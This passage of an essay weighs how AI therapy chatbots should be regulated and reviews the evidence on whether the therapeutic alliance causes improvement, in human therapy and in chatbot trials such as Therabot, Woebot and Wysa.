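A company could also exploit a rule based on roles by building a chatbot that wins people's trust, remembers their secrets and messages them when they stay away, while stating in its terms of service that none of this is therapy. It would keep the commercial benefits of the relationship without taking on a therapist's duties to users.

Character.AI shows what this can mean for confidentiality and endings. Hengesbach and Winters describe in *No license required* how the platform emailed users to say that a therapy character had messaged them. In October 2026, the company filed for bankruptcy and announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind down the platform if it couldn't find a suitable buyer. Giella (2026) reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that attorneys general from 41 states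 and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of users' data. Maryland's attorney general said that children had trusted the chatbots with their "innermost thoughts and deepest fears". People who had confided in a therapist character for a year could lose it and have their conversations pass to a new owner.

Defenders of the role view can reply that therapists aren't the only people with duties. If a company's chatbot invites users to confide in it, legislators could require the company to protect what users tell it, respond to crises and give notice before shutting down. New York already has a crisis rule for companion chatbots. With such duties in place, a company would gain less by disclaiming therapy. But legislators would then be regulating warm conversation because of its effects on people, and the rule against simulated therapy would be only one part of the protection users need.

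### Supervision instead of a ban

The R Street Institute's *Mental Health Professionals Should Oversee AI, Not Face Sanctions for Doing So*, a commentary from a free-market think tank, argues that Illinois has misplaced the duties. The limits on therapists rule out even closely monitored uses of AI, such as journaling, practising social skills or structured anxiety exercises. Yet R Street says an unlicensed life coach can guide a client through a chatbot session, and people can keep using commercial wellness apps.

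R Street overstates the exemptions. They don't name life coaches or wellness apps, and a life coach who offered therapy would still break the law. But the objection is serious for anyone who thinks duties are what matter. Psychologists have already accepted those duties and could lose their licences for neglecting them, so they are an odd group to exclude. Illinois already lets therapists use AI for "supplementary support" if they take full responsibility for its outputs and the client consents. The state could extend that principle to supervised conversations between clients and chatbots.

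The alternative is to permit AI therapy with conditions, as Utah does. The best argument for this is that people already use chatbots for therapy, often with no professional able to see the conversations. Amir and colleagues cite a 2026 American Psychological Association survey in which 39% of psychologists reported that patients used AI to diagnose themselves. If therapists could supervise these conversations, they could spot a man with OCD asking the same question every night, or a user planning to stop a medication. R Street adds that the Illinois law prevents licensed professionals from overseeing even a study meant to catch dangerous advice before release.

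Most of a therapist's duties could also apply to a company. The law can require it to keep conversations confidential, plan for crises and compensate people it harms. A regulator can demand evidence of competence before a product goes on sale and withdraw permission later, much as a board revokes a licence. Iftikhar and colleagues similarly suggest regular audits, penalties, certification modelled on medical device approval, and a trained professional who monitors users for signs of distress. Someone who thinks therapy is a role could accept these rules, since they would forbid therapy without accountability but allow AI therapy with it.

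The natural US regulator for such products is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, including software. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health in November 2025. In 2026, after Pennsylvania filed its lawsuit, the agency signalled interest in what the Petrie-Flom Center essay calls a "licensure-inspired approach" to reviewing generative AI devices before they go on sale. The comparison with licensing makes sense because nobody can check in advance every sentence a language model might produce. Licensing boards face the same problem with new therapists, so they test general competence and keep the power to intervene later.

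However, the FDA's authority depends largely on what a product's maker intends it for. A company that sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression would need to satisfy the agency, while one that sells a general-purpose chatbot and disclaims therapy might never have to. Strict review could encourage companies to choose the second option. The woman who writes at two in the morning would then get a warm reply from a product that no board or device regulator had examined, unless legislators also attached some duties to the act of comforting people.

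## Whether the alliance causes improvement

Legislators have more reason to attach duties to comforting people if comfort affects whether those people get better. Step 1 of the argument implies that it does, since it holds that much of therapy's benefit comes from the alliance and empathy. Hundreds of studies of human therapy show that the alliance predicts who improves, but it is much harder to show that the alliance helps cause the improvement.

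### How well the alliance predicts outcomes

Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018), in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, combined 295 independent studies with more than 30,000 patients. In face-to-face therapy, the correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.278 (95% confidence interval 0.256 to 0.299), and only 2% of the studies found a negative correlation. The correlation didn't differ significantly between kinds of therapy, but it was weaker for people with substance use problems (0.14) than for people with depression (0.26). It also varied a good deal between studies, perhaps partly because researchers used 39 different measures of the alliance.

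In 23 samples of people who had therapy at a distance, mostly structured online courses of CBT, the correlation was almost the same, at 0.275. The samples had only 1,178 clients in total, but the result suggests that the alliance matters even when the therapist isn't in the room, which looks encouraging for chatbots. A later and larger meta-analysis of therapy by video or telephone, *The association between quality of therapeutic alliance and treatment outcomes in teletherapy* (2024), found a correlation of only 0.15 in 4,862 participants. One possible explanation in the paper is that the therapist has less influence at a distance.

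Squaring 0.278 gives 0.077, so the alliance predicts about 8% of the variation in outcomes. If we divided 200 clients into the 100 with the stronger alliances and the 100 with the weaker ones, and there were no correlation, about 50 in each group would do better than the median client. If alliance and outcome both follow bell curves and have a straight-line relation (strictly, if they are jointly normal), the proportion in the stronger group is ½ + arcsin(r)/π. For r = 0.278 this is 0.59, so about 59 of the clients with stronger alliances do better than the median, against 41 of those with weaker ones. The psychotherapy researcher Kaiser (2025) gives the same figure of 0.59 in *How important is the therapeutic relationship?*

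Some of the same researchers elsewhere give 5% instead of 8%, but that figure is for the early alliance. In the 2018 meta-analysis, alliance ratings from the first five sessions correlated with outcome at 0.22, which squares to about 5%, while ratings from the last few sessions correlated at 0.30. Measurements taken at nearly the same time usually correlate more closely. A client near the end of therapy also has a good idea of whether it has worked, which may influence what they say about the therapist. The early figure is therefore the better guide to whether the alliance causes improvement.

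| Alliance measured | Correlation with outcome | Variation explained | Better than median, of 100 with stronger alliances | Better than median, of 100 with weaker alliances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face, all studies | 0.278 | 8% | 59 | 41 |
| First five sessions | 0.22 | 5% | 57 | 43 |
| Last few sessions | 0.30 | 9% | 60 | 40 |
| Video or telephone therapy | 0.15 | 2% | 55 | 45 |

The 8% reflects only differences between clients, so it isn't the alliance's share of the benefit of therapy. If every therapist in a study formed an equally good alliance with every client, the correlation would be zero, even if nobody could have improved without the alliance. A small percentage therefore doesn't refute the view that the relationship is the treatment, but it doesn't support it either. The same 59 and 41 could appear if the alliance did nothing and some third thing produced both good alliances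 and good outcomes.

### Clients who are already improving

Suppose a man's depression starts to lift in the second week of therapy because his new medication is working. He feels grateful and rates his alliance with his therapist highly in the third week. By the end of therapy he has recovered. His early alliance rating predicted his recovery, even though the medication led to both.

Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020) tested this explanation in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* by analysing individual records from 17 studies, with 5,350 patients in nine countries. The patients had typically rated their symptoms at the start of each session and the alliance at the end. The researchers compared each patient's ratings over the first seven sessions with that patient's own average, to see whether an unusually good alliance came before unusually mild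 symptoms or the other way round.

When a patient rated the alliance one standard deviation above their own usual level, their symptoms at the next session were 0.065 standard deviations lower than usual. When their symptoms at the start of a session were one standard deviation worse than usual, they rated the alliance 0.148 standard deviations lower at the end of that session. Both figures account for the previous session's ratings.

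The second effect is more than twice as large as the first, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the second covers a single session of about 50 minutes while the first has to last about a week. So the difference in size doesn't show that improvement does more for the alliance than the alliance does for improvement.

Comparing patients with themselves from one week to the next rules out explanations that hardly change in that time, such as a trusting nature or a supportive family. Medication could still explain the result, since it might raise a patient's opinion of the therapist one week and relieve more of his symptoms the next. The patients also filled in both questionnaires, so a good mood could have improved both scores.

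Christoph Flückiger calls the pattern a "positive upward spiral" in the University of Zurich's *Trustful Collaboration Critical for Outcome of Therapy*. A good session makes the next week slightly easier, and an easier week makes the next session go better. Even a weekly effect of 0.065 could add up this way. But the spiral seems to be weakest for the people who most need it. The alliance had less effect on the next session's symptoms in patients with generally worse symptoms and in those with generally weaker alliances.

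Newer studies haven't settled whether the alliance affects symptoms more than symptoms affect the alliance. *Reciprocal Dynamics of Therapeutic Alliance and Depressive Symptoms* also found effects in both directions, in hospital patients with persistent depression. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* found that a stronger alliance predicted milder symptoms later, while symptoms didn't significantly predict the later alliance. But that analysis covered only 86 people and compared them with one another, so the result could arise because more trusting people tend to have both stronger alliances and milder symptoms.

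### Clients who would have done well anyway

Some people start therapy with milder problems, more supportive friends or more practice at trusting others. They may get on better with their therapist and also recover faster, without the better relationship causing the faster recovery.

Researchers can adjust for such differences by testing whether the alliance still predicts outcomes among clients who started out alike. *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2020) covers 60 samples, with 6,061 participants, that had data on the correlation between alliance and outcome and on clients' characteristics at intake, features of the treatment such as the therapist's competence, or both. With or without adjustment, the correlation stayed between 0.23 and 0.31. If severe symptoms at intake explained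 the correlation, it should have shrunk much more after adjusting for them.

This is good evidence against the explanations that researchers measured, but it can't rule out others. An obvious one to consider is the client's readiness to change. *A multilevel meta-analysis of client and therapist predictors for alliance quality* (2025), which covers 130 studies and 12,449 clients, found that clients with more resources and greater readiness tended to form better alliances. Clients who are ready to change may well also do their therapy homework, so readiness could explain both the better alliance and the improvement.

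*Mechanisms activated pretreatment* (2025) describes a trial with 100 depressed patients in which researchers measured the alliance twice before the patients met their therapists. Changes between those two ratings predicted both how the alliance developed and how far symptoms fell during treatment. The patients could not yet have bonded with their therapists, so the early ratings presumably reflected hopes and expectations. If so, alliance questionnaires may partly measure the hope that Frank thought all healers raise.

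In *Psychological treatments for early psychosis can be beneficial or harmful*, Goldsmith, Lewis and colleagues (2015) used *instrumental variable analysis* to try to account for other explanations of improvement, even ones nobody had measured. In their trial, 308 people in a first or second episode of psychosis were randomly assigned to CBT, supportive counselling or routine care alone. Patients can't form an alliance with a therapist they never see, so the researchers could use the random offer of therapy as a starting point. They used characteristics such as years of education, and how long the psychosis had gone untreated, to predict who would attend more sessions and form better alliances if offered therapy. If the people with better predicted alliances also gained more from the offer, the alliance was probably helping.

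For patients with the best possible alliance, each extra session lowered the score on a standard scale of symptoms by 2.91 points 18 months later (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 4.91). For those with the worst possible alliance, each extra session raised it by 7.74 points (1.03 to 14.45). The model is linear, so sessions start to help at an alliance of about 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 7. Psychiatrists who didn't know which treatment the patients had received rated the symptoms, so a patient's good mood couldn't have directly influenced both the alliance and symptom scores.

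Goldsmith and colleagues call this the first demonstration that the alliance has a causal effect on symptoms. That is true only if their assumptions hold. One assumption is that education affects what patients gain from therapy only through the number of sessions and the alliance. If better-educated patients also make better use of the same advice, the method wrongly attributes that difference to the alliance. Alliance scores were also missing for 45% of the treated patients, and the confidence intervals are wide. Still, the study suggests that more conversation isn't always better and that a bad relationship may do harm.

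### Therapists who do well with everyone

The therapist's general skill could also explain the link between alliance and improvement. According to Wampold, some therapists form stronger alliances than others with a range of patients. These therapists may be better at everything, including explaining and planning. Their patients would then like them more and recover faster, even if liking the therapist had no effect on recovery.

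*Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship* (Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) tested whether therapists contribute to the correlation between alliance and outcome, using the number of patients per therapist in 152 studies. Differences in alliance within a study can come partly from some therapists being better than others, but not if one therapist treats every patient. The correlation depended on this ratio, even after the researchers adjusted for who rated the alliance, the measure used, the study's design and whether patients had personality disorders. So therapists probably account for part of the correlation, and clients' own traits can't explain all of it.

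By contrast, *A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health* found that therapists whose young clients generally reported strong alliances were no more likely to have clients with good outcomes. But an individual client was more likely to have a good outcome if they felt their own alliance was strong. In a trial of treatment for chronic fatigue syndrome, *Therapist Effects and the Impact of Early Therapeutic Alliance on Symptomatic Outcome* found that neither the choice of therapist nor the alliance predicted improvement, although the trial was large enough to detect moderate effects.

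It matters for chatbots whether the therapist or the client contributes more, because one model may talk to millions of people, as if they all had the same therapist. If the therapist's contribution is large, the model's good or bad habits could affect all of them at once.

Flückiger, Del Re, Horvath and Wampold wrote most of these meta-analyses together. Horvath developed the Working Alliance Inventory, and Wampold is the best-known advocate of the contextual model. Others can check their numbers, and they discuss the limits of their evidence frankly, but allegiance can affect researchers who study relationships as well as those who study techniques.

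### Why researchers can't simply randomise it

A trial that gave half the clients a good alliance and half a poor one could in principle show whether the alliance causes improvement, but Flückiger and colleagues argue in the 2018 paper that such a trial is impossible both ethically and conceptually. Nobody should deliberately give a depressed person a bad relationship with their therapist. Researchers also can't assign an alliance like a pill, because it develops between two people and depends on both.

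Researchers can randomise the therapist's behaviour or training, but not the alliance itself. Such an experiment would be evidence about the alliance's effect if the change improved the alliance, clients then did better, and the change didn't help them in some other way. Experiments have had trouble even improving the alliance.

- **Changing the therapist's style.** Schamong, Bollmann and colleagues (2022), in *Can we Modulate Therapeutic Interpersonal Style Experimentally to Address Alliance?*, randomly assigned 64 healthy students to a counsellor with either a neutral, distant style or a much friendlier one. According to Kaiser, the first studies of neutral and warm styles found that clients rated the alliance equally highly with both.
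- **Training therapists in the alliance.** Tasca, Ravitz and colleagues (2023), in *Training Community-Based Psychotherapists to Maintain a Therapeutic Alliance*, randomly assigned 40 therapists, who treated 117 patients, to training or no training. Over six sessions, the trained therapists thought that their alliances were growing faster. Their patients' ratings showed no such difference.
- **Changing how sessions begin.** *Mindfulness and progressive muscle relaxation as standardized session‐introduction in individual therapy* describes a trial with 162 patients in which some sessions opened with a mindfulness exercise. It improved neither the alliance nor the patients' symptoms compared with the other groups.

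The finding about style is a problem for step 2 of the argument as well as step 1. If a distant counsellor can form as good an alliance as a warm one, warmth and the alliance are less closely connected than the argument assumes. But healthy students may be easy to please, and people in real distress might care more about a counsellor's warmth.

Training therapists to repair ruptures in the relationship looks somewhat more promising. Kaiser reports that it improved clients' outcomes, but only when the therapists practised CBT. The training could have worked through the alliance, or it could have made therapists better at handling disagreement in general. There is also little basic research on ruptures. Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues (2026), in *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes*, looked for studies that directly measured ruptures and related them to outcomes, and only four publications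 met their criteria.

*Modified Alliance-Focused Training with Doubling* (Gumz, Kästner and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger randomised trial, planned at several centres, which will test whether training therapists to handle ruptures prevents bad outcomes in therapy for depression. Chatbots may also make such experiments easier, because a developer can give half of the users a warm version and the other half a neutral one with the same advice, whereas human therapists can't reliably switch their warmth on and off.

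### Goals, tasks and the bond

Even if the alliance causes improvement, agreement on goals and tasks may matter more than the bond. A chatbot that only comforts people could supply something like the bond, but it would supply little of that agreement.

A transcript in Flückiger and colleagues' 2018 paper illustrates the difference. A man in therapy for anxiety is supposed to keep a diary of his thoughts, which he calls "damned silly stuff". The therapist agrees that it is hard work, but asks whether he means the thoughts or the diary. The man turns out to be afraid of looking honestly at a wilder side of himself that he gave up when he married, and he isn't sure whether to discuss the diary with his wife. The therapist suggests they could take it in steps. If the therapist had only sympathised about the diary, the reply would have been warm, but the man might never have filled it in.

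Few studies separate the three components well. *Does the Quality of the Working Alliance Predict Treatment Outcome* reports separate correlations for 40 people who had online therapy for trauma. Patients' ratings of agreement on goals and on tasks each had an average correlation with improvement of about 0.20 across five measures of symptoms, while their ratings of the bond averaged only 0.04. That fits the idea that agreement, rather than the bond, leads to improvement. But with 40 patients, a correlation has to be above about 0.31 to be statistically significant, and none of the correlations for the separate components was that large.

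*The change of working alliance and the association to treatment outcome*, a study of online therapy after pregnancy loss, found no such gap. Changes in grief correlated with changes in the bond at 0.29, in goals at 0.27 and in tasks at 0.24. Perhaps the bond matters more in therapy for grief than in therapy for trauma, where patients have to do difficult exercises. The difference between the two studies may also be due to chance.

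The clearest evidence that tasks matter comes from research on OCD. *The therapeutic alliance in cognitive-behavioral therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder* reviews eight studies of whether the alliance predicts improvement in CBT. In three of them, patients with a better alliance or more agreement on tasks did more of the exposure exercises, and doing the exercises accounted for the whole benefit of the alliance or agreement. Two of those three studies used overlapping groups of patients. In the recent studies that measured the alliance and symptoms most often, the alliance had no effect on symptoms.

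For the man who fears door handles, then, a good alliance may help mainly by getting him to touch one. If he has a warm conversation and then goes home and washes his hands, he has missed the exposure that helps.

Kaiser describes a group of Dutch clinics that treat thousands of people with PTSD every year and give each patient a different therapist for every session. The treatment still seems to work well, which is an even stronger challenge to the importance of the bond. Patients there have little chance to form a lasting bond with any one therapist, but they can still agree with the whole team about the goal and the exercises, and they may come to trust the clinic as people trust a hospital. So a lasting personal bond probably isn't necessary for every treatment, but these results don't show that the alliance as a whole is useless.

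Warmth may still help without a plan. Supportive therapy relieved depression with little besides listening and acceptance. But the patients in those trials had agreed to see a therapist about their depression, so they already had a goal, and many of them probably saw talking about it as the task. Bordin made a similar exception for client-centred therapy. Someone who starts by asking a chatbot about a spreadsheet and ends up telling it about their divorce hasn't clearly agreed to a goal or a task.

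### Whether the alliance "drives" improvement

In 2018, Flückiger and colleagues called the alliance a "moderate causal facilitative factor" in the language of studies that follow people over time, but immediately added that such studies don't establish cause in the experimental sense. Kaiser is more sceptical and thinks nobody can conclude that a better alliance leads to better results until researchers find a reliable way to change the alliance.

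The evidence supports, at most, the claim that in human therapy a better alliance probably contributes a small amount to improvement, and improvement strengthens the alliance in return. The alliance predicts improvement after adjustment for how ill clients were at the start, and it predicts changes within the same person from one week to the next. The analysis of the psychosis trial also suggests that the alliance affects improvement. It would be surprising if something else explained all of these findings.

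"Drives" is therefore the wrong verb. It suggests that the alliance is the main cause of improvement and that improvement doesn't also strengthen the alliance, and the evidence supports neither claim. The wording of step 1, "produce much of therapy's benefit", is also too strong if it refers to the alliance alone. The trials of supportive therapy are better evidence for step 1, at least for depression, but they tested a whole package that included a human listener, regular appointments and the hope that comes with being in treatment. A chatbot that is merely warm provides only some of that package, and nobody knows how much of the benefit it provides.

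## Whether people form an alliance with chatbots and benefit

People were confiding in software long before it could offer much of that. In 1966, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that searched a user's message for keywords and built a reply around them. Its best-known script imitated a therapist of Carl Rogers's school. If a user typed that they were unhappy, ELIZA might ask how long they had been unhappy. If it found no keyword, it could reply "Please go on." Weizenbaum chose this kind of therapist because they can keep a conversation going while seeming to know almost nothing about the world.

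The way people took to ELIZA dismayed its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum. His secretary had watched him work on the program and knew what it was, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. So people will tell a machine private things even when they know it is a machine. Steps 2 and 3 of the argument make the stronger claims that a warm chatbot supplies an alliance and that its users improve more than they would have without it.

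### Questionnaires written for human therapists

Researchers usually test step 2 by replacing "therapist" with "chatbot" in an alliance questionnaire. For example, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2025), in *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*, asked users how much they agreed that "The chatbot and I were working towards mutually agreed upon goals".

The questionnaire's statements about tasks apply best to a chatbot, because a user can judge whether an exercise makes sense whoever suggested it. Agreement on goals is harder to interpret, because a chatbot may go along with nearly any goal the user names, while a therapist could have objected. Statements about the bond are the hardest to adapt, since they are usually about whether the therapist likes and appreciates the client. A user who answers "always" may believe that the software likes them,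 or may only mean that it behaves as if it did, and the score is the same either way. There is also no therapist to fill in the therapist's version of the questionnaire.

Tong and colleagues designed a new scale for software. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) describes it as covering qualities such as availability, flexibility and nonjudgmental responses. Using it avoids asking whether a program appreciates anyone, but researchers can't directly compare its scores with those for human therapists.

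The best-known alliance scores for a chatbot come from a 2021 analysis, published by JMIR, of questionnaires from 36,070 Woebot users. Alison Darcy, who founded the company behind Woebot, was one of the researchers, so the company had an interest in the result. Users' bond with Woebot averaged 3.8 out of 5, similar to the averages of 3.8 and 4 in earlier studies of group and individual CBT. But agreement on goals averaged 3.25 and agreement on tasks only 2.99, according to MobiHealthNews' *Mental health chatbot does best when acknowledging it's not human*.

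The app asked for these ratings three to five days after people signed up, while the studies of human therapy had asked after two to six weeks. Anyone who disliked Woebot at once may have deleted it before the question appeared. Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022) later studied another therapy chatbot in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*. They collected alliance ratings from 1,205 users with signs of anxiety or depression, but only 226 answered again three days later, which shows how quickly users can drop out. The first ratings averaged 3.64 overall and 3.98 for the bond. Some of the researchers worked for Wysa's maker.

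*Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents* reports an average alliance score of 4.10 for Pat, a chatbot for parents, and cites a figure of about 3.8 for human psychotherapy. Pat probably scored higher because advice for parents demands less of people than treatment for a disorder does, not because parents get on better with Pat than patients do with their therapists. Alliance scores may also be rather insensitive, as the first experiments with warm and neutral counsellors suggested.

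A high alliance score is good evidence that users found a chatbot cooperative and felt well treated, and people do form an alliance with software in that sense. The studies of Woebot and Wysa weren't designed to test whether that alliance helps them.

### The Therabot trial

In 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot that writes its own replies. They recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms, according to *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, a summary by C4TBH, a Dartmouth research centre. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that 142 had depression, 116 had generalised anxiety and 89 were at high risk of an eating disorder, so many had more than one of these problems. The researchers randomly assigned 106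 people to use the chatbot, Therabot, and 104 to a waiting list. For four weeks, Therabot's users got daily prompts to talk to it, and they could keep using it for another four weeks without prompts.

The researchers measured depression with the PHQ-9, which has nine questions and is scored from 0 to 27. After four weeks, scores had fallen by an average of 6.13 points among Therabot's users and 2.63 points among people on the waiting list. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.93 and 4.22 points. Therabot's users also improved more on anxiety (d = 0.84 at four weeks, 95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.30) and on worries about weight (d = 0.82, 0.26 to 1.37). Both advantages were a little smaller at eight weeks. Only seven people dropped out of the study.

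Participants rated the alliance at 3.59 out of 5 on average, which the researchers considered comparable to ratings by outpatients in psychotherapy. The standard deviation was 1.27, against 0.8 in the Woebot study, so people disagreed a good deal about Therabot. Their use of it also varied widely, from 1 message to 1,557, with an average of 260. Dartmouth says in *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that people trusted Therabot about as much as they would a mental health professional.

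These are good results for a therapy chatbot, but they are little evidence that warmth helped. The team trained Therabot on dialogues that experts had written or selected, and based it on recent forms of CBT, so it offered techniques as well as empathy. Staff reviewed every reply after Therabot sent it, and intervened 15 times over safety and 13 times to correct something inappropriate. About 27% of the participants were already having other treatment, and everyone knew which group they were in. In the first four weeks, people on the waiting list improved by over 40% as much as Therabot's users did, so at most about 3.5 of the 6.13 points can be attributed to Therabot.

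### Comparisons with something other than a waiting list

Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list can't show which part of the chatbot helps people. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, a review from October 2026, still calls for larger trials, ideally with active controls. Two recent trials compared a chatbot with something else people could do about their problems.

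Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, tested a therapy chatbot called ChatMind against ordinary ChatGPT. ChatMind follows solution-focused therapy, in which the client looks for a small step that would improve their situation. The analysis covered 147 adults who weren't in psychiatric treatment. Over three weeks, 44 were to have nine sessions with ChatMind, 60 were to have nine conversations with ChatGPT, and 43 did neither.

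PHQ-9 depression scores fell 2.67 points more with ChatMind than in the untreated group (d = 0.47), and 2.47 points more with ChatGPT (d = 0.44). Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, wellbeing or a second measure of depression. ChatMind did not do significantly better than ChatGPT on any measure.

This is the most direct evidence for step 3 for a general-purpose chatbot, but it is weak. The researchers didn't plan the comparison between ChatGPT and no treatment in advance, and they didn't adjust it for the number of comparisons they made. Dropout was also a serious problem. According to the paper's text, 92 of the 147 participants completed the final survey, but one of its tables lists 76 dropouts. Both chatbots' advantages were below 3.3 points, which Kuta and colleagues treat as the smallest change that matters to patients. (Therabot's advantage of 3.5 points is just above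 that threshold.) The researchers also recruited some participants through a wellbeing app owned by ChatMind's parent company.

Even if the result is right, ChatMind's method may have added nothing to a friendly conversation, or ChatGPT may have supplied much the same techniques. The researchers had told people to talk to ChatGPT as if it were a therapy chatbot, and general-purpose chatbots readily offer suggestions and psychological explanations. The difference between the two chatbots is also uncertain, with a confidence interval running from about 0.4 standard deviations in ChatGPT's favour to nearly 0.5 in ChatMind's.

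Vowels and colleagues came closer to testing a warm, reflective AI. They instructed their chatbot, Amanda, to act as a relationship therapist, reflect what people said, validate and empathise, ask one question at a time, and offer no advice until after at least ten exchanges. They compared 130 people who discussed a relationship problem with Amanda for up to half an hour with 128 who did a writing exercise, in which they described a recent conflict with their partner and then considered how a neutral person who wished them both well would see it.

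Amanda's users rated the alliance at 4.75 out of 6 and mostly agreed that they had felt listened to. Over the next two weeks, both they and the people who did the writing exercise improved on 13 of 14 measures. Amanda's users did better on only one, a pattern in which one partner raises a problem and the other withdraws, and that advantage was gone by the second week. So although they felt listened to and rated the alliance highly, they got no more lasting benefit than people who only wrote. Amanda may still have helped, since the writing exercise has helped couples in earlier research, but without an untreated group nobody can tell how much either group would have improved anyway.

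ELIZA has served as an active control. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, pooled two British trials in which one group used MYLO, a scripted chatbot that helps people work through a problem, and the other talked to ELIZA. On average, ELIZA did slightly better, by 0.17 for depression and 0.19 for anxiety, but the confidence intervals are so wide that they include anything from a large advantage for ELIZA to a medium one for MYLO. Even equal results wouldn't show that ELIZA's reflections helped, because the results would also be equal if neither program worked.

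### Whether alliance scores predict improvement

Researchers have rarely checked whether the alliance predicts improvement with chatbots as it does in human therapy. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, found that few trials measured the alliance, and those that did measured it inconsistently. Kuta and colleagues didn't measure the alliance.

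In a Swedish trial, *Anna vs. Judith*, Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 102 adults with social anxiety to a waiting list or to one of two AI coaches built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One coach used CBT, and the other used psychodynamic therapy, which explores the feelings that anxiety may be covering up. Participants rated their alliance with the coach every week on a scale with a maximum of 30. The average ratings were already about 22 in the first week. By the fourth week, they had reached 24 for the CBT coach and 25 for the psychodynamic one.

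Despite these high ratings, neither group was significantly less anxious than the waiting list after four weeks (d = 0.43 for the psychodynamic coach and 0.18 for the CBT coach), partly because people on the waiting list had also improved (d = 0.54). A month later, the psychodynamic group was significantly less anxious than the waiting list (d = 0.65), but the CBT group still wasn't.

Among the 38 users with enough data, a better alliance in the fourth week was associated with milder anxiety at the end (d = 0.60). That is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.29, almost the same as in face-to-face therapy. But the result wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09), and with so few people the analysis could reliably detect only an effect twice as large. The fourth week was also the last week of treatment, when users already knew whether they felt better. The result is consistent with the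 alliance working the same way with chatbots, but it is also quite likely to be chance.

So none of these trials has shown that users who feel a stronger alliance with a chatbot later improve more. In a meta-analysis, *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) had reviewers score the chatbots in 11 trials on features such as emotional responsiveness, meaning how well a chatbot adapts its empathy to the user. More people completed the treatment when the chatbot was more responsive, but responsiveness was not consistently linked to improvement in depression.

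That fits the idea that warmth mainly keeps people coming back. But the reviewers had to rely on published descriptions of the chatbots, and 11 trials are too few to separate the effect of one feature from those of the others.

### What the pooled trials show

Recent meta-analyses show fairly consistently that chatbots built for mental health reduce depression a little, but their results for anxiety differ. The newest, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, appeared in November 2026 and covers only chatbots that deliver CBT. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of reviews, includes an older and broader meta-analysis of 18 trials. In the table, positive numbers favour the chatbot (or MYLO, in the comparison with ELIZA).

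| Source | Compared with | Depression (95% confidence interval) | Anxiety (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* | Various control groups | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62), 10 trials | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15), 8 trials |
| Shao and colleagues, university students | Waiting lists and other minimal controls | 0.41 (0.27 to 0.56), 3 trials | 0.44 (0.27 to 0.60), 4 trials |
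| Shao and colleagues, university students | ELIZA | −0.17 (−0.91 to 0.58), 2 trials | −0.19 (−0.94 to 0.56), 2 trials |
| Huang and colleagues | Various control groups | 0.46 (−0.10 to 1.02), 11 trials | Not analysed |
| Meta-analysis in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* | Mostly waiting lists, books and usual care | 0.26 (0.17 to 0.34) | 0.19 (0.09 to 0.29) |

Huang and colleagues' estimate for depression is the largest in the table but isn't statistically significant, because the trials differed so much. Huang and colleagues expect the effect in a new trial to fall between 1.50 in the chatbot's favour and 0.58 against it. Shao and colleagues rate the certainty of their evidence as low for the minimal controls and very low for ELIZA.

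Many of these trials used older, scripted chatbots, and even the newer trials used models that companies have since replaced. A current model might do better. But nearly all the chatbots delivered some kind of treatment, usually CBT, so testing a better model wouldn't by itself separate the benefit of the treatment from the benefit of companionship.

### Chatbots that nobody sells as therapy

People also report something like an alliance with chatbots that weren't built for therapy. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a survey from September 2026, people who used AI chatbots more often for their mental health reported a stronger alliance with them. Frequent use may strengthen the alliance, or people who feel a stronger alliance may use the chatbots more often.

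Volpato and colleagues asked 24 regular users to keep diaries about the emotional support they got from general-purpose and companion chatbots, and then interviewed them. All 24 mentioned convenience, and one wrote, "it's there whenever I'm in trouble". They also trusted the chatbots more as they became familiar with them and the replies became more personal, and because they knew they controlled the conversation. A therapist's client has less control and sometimes benefits from that, for instance when the therapist returns to a subject the client would like to drop.

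The largest study of such conversations is *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), by Claude's developer, Anthropic. The company used an automated system to sort about 4.5 million conversations from two weeks in April 2025. It classed 2.9% as *affective*, meaning that people talked to Claude about personal matters for emotional or psychological reasons. Most of these were about personal growth or relationships with other people. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

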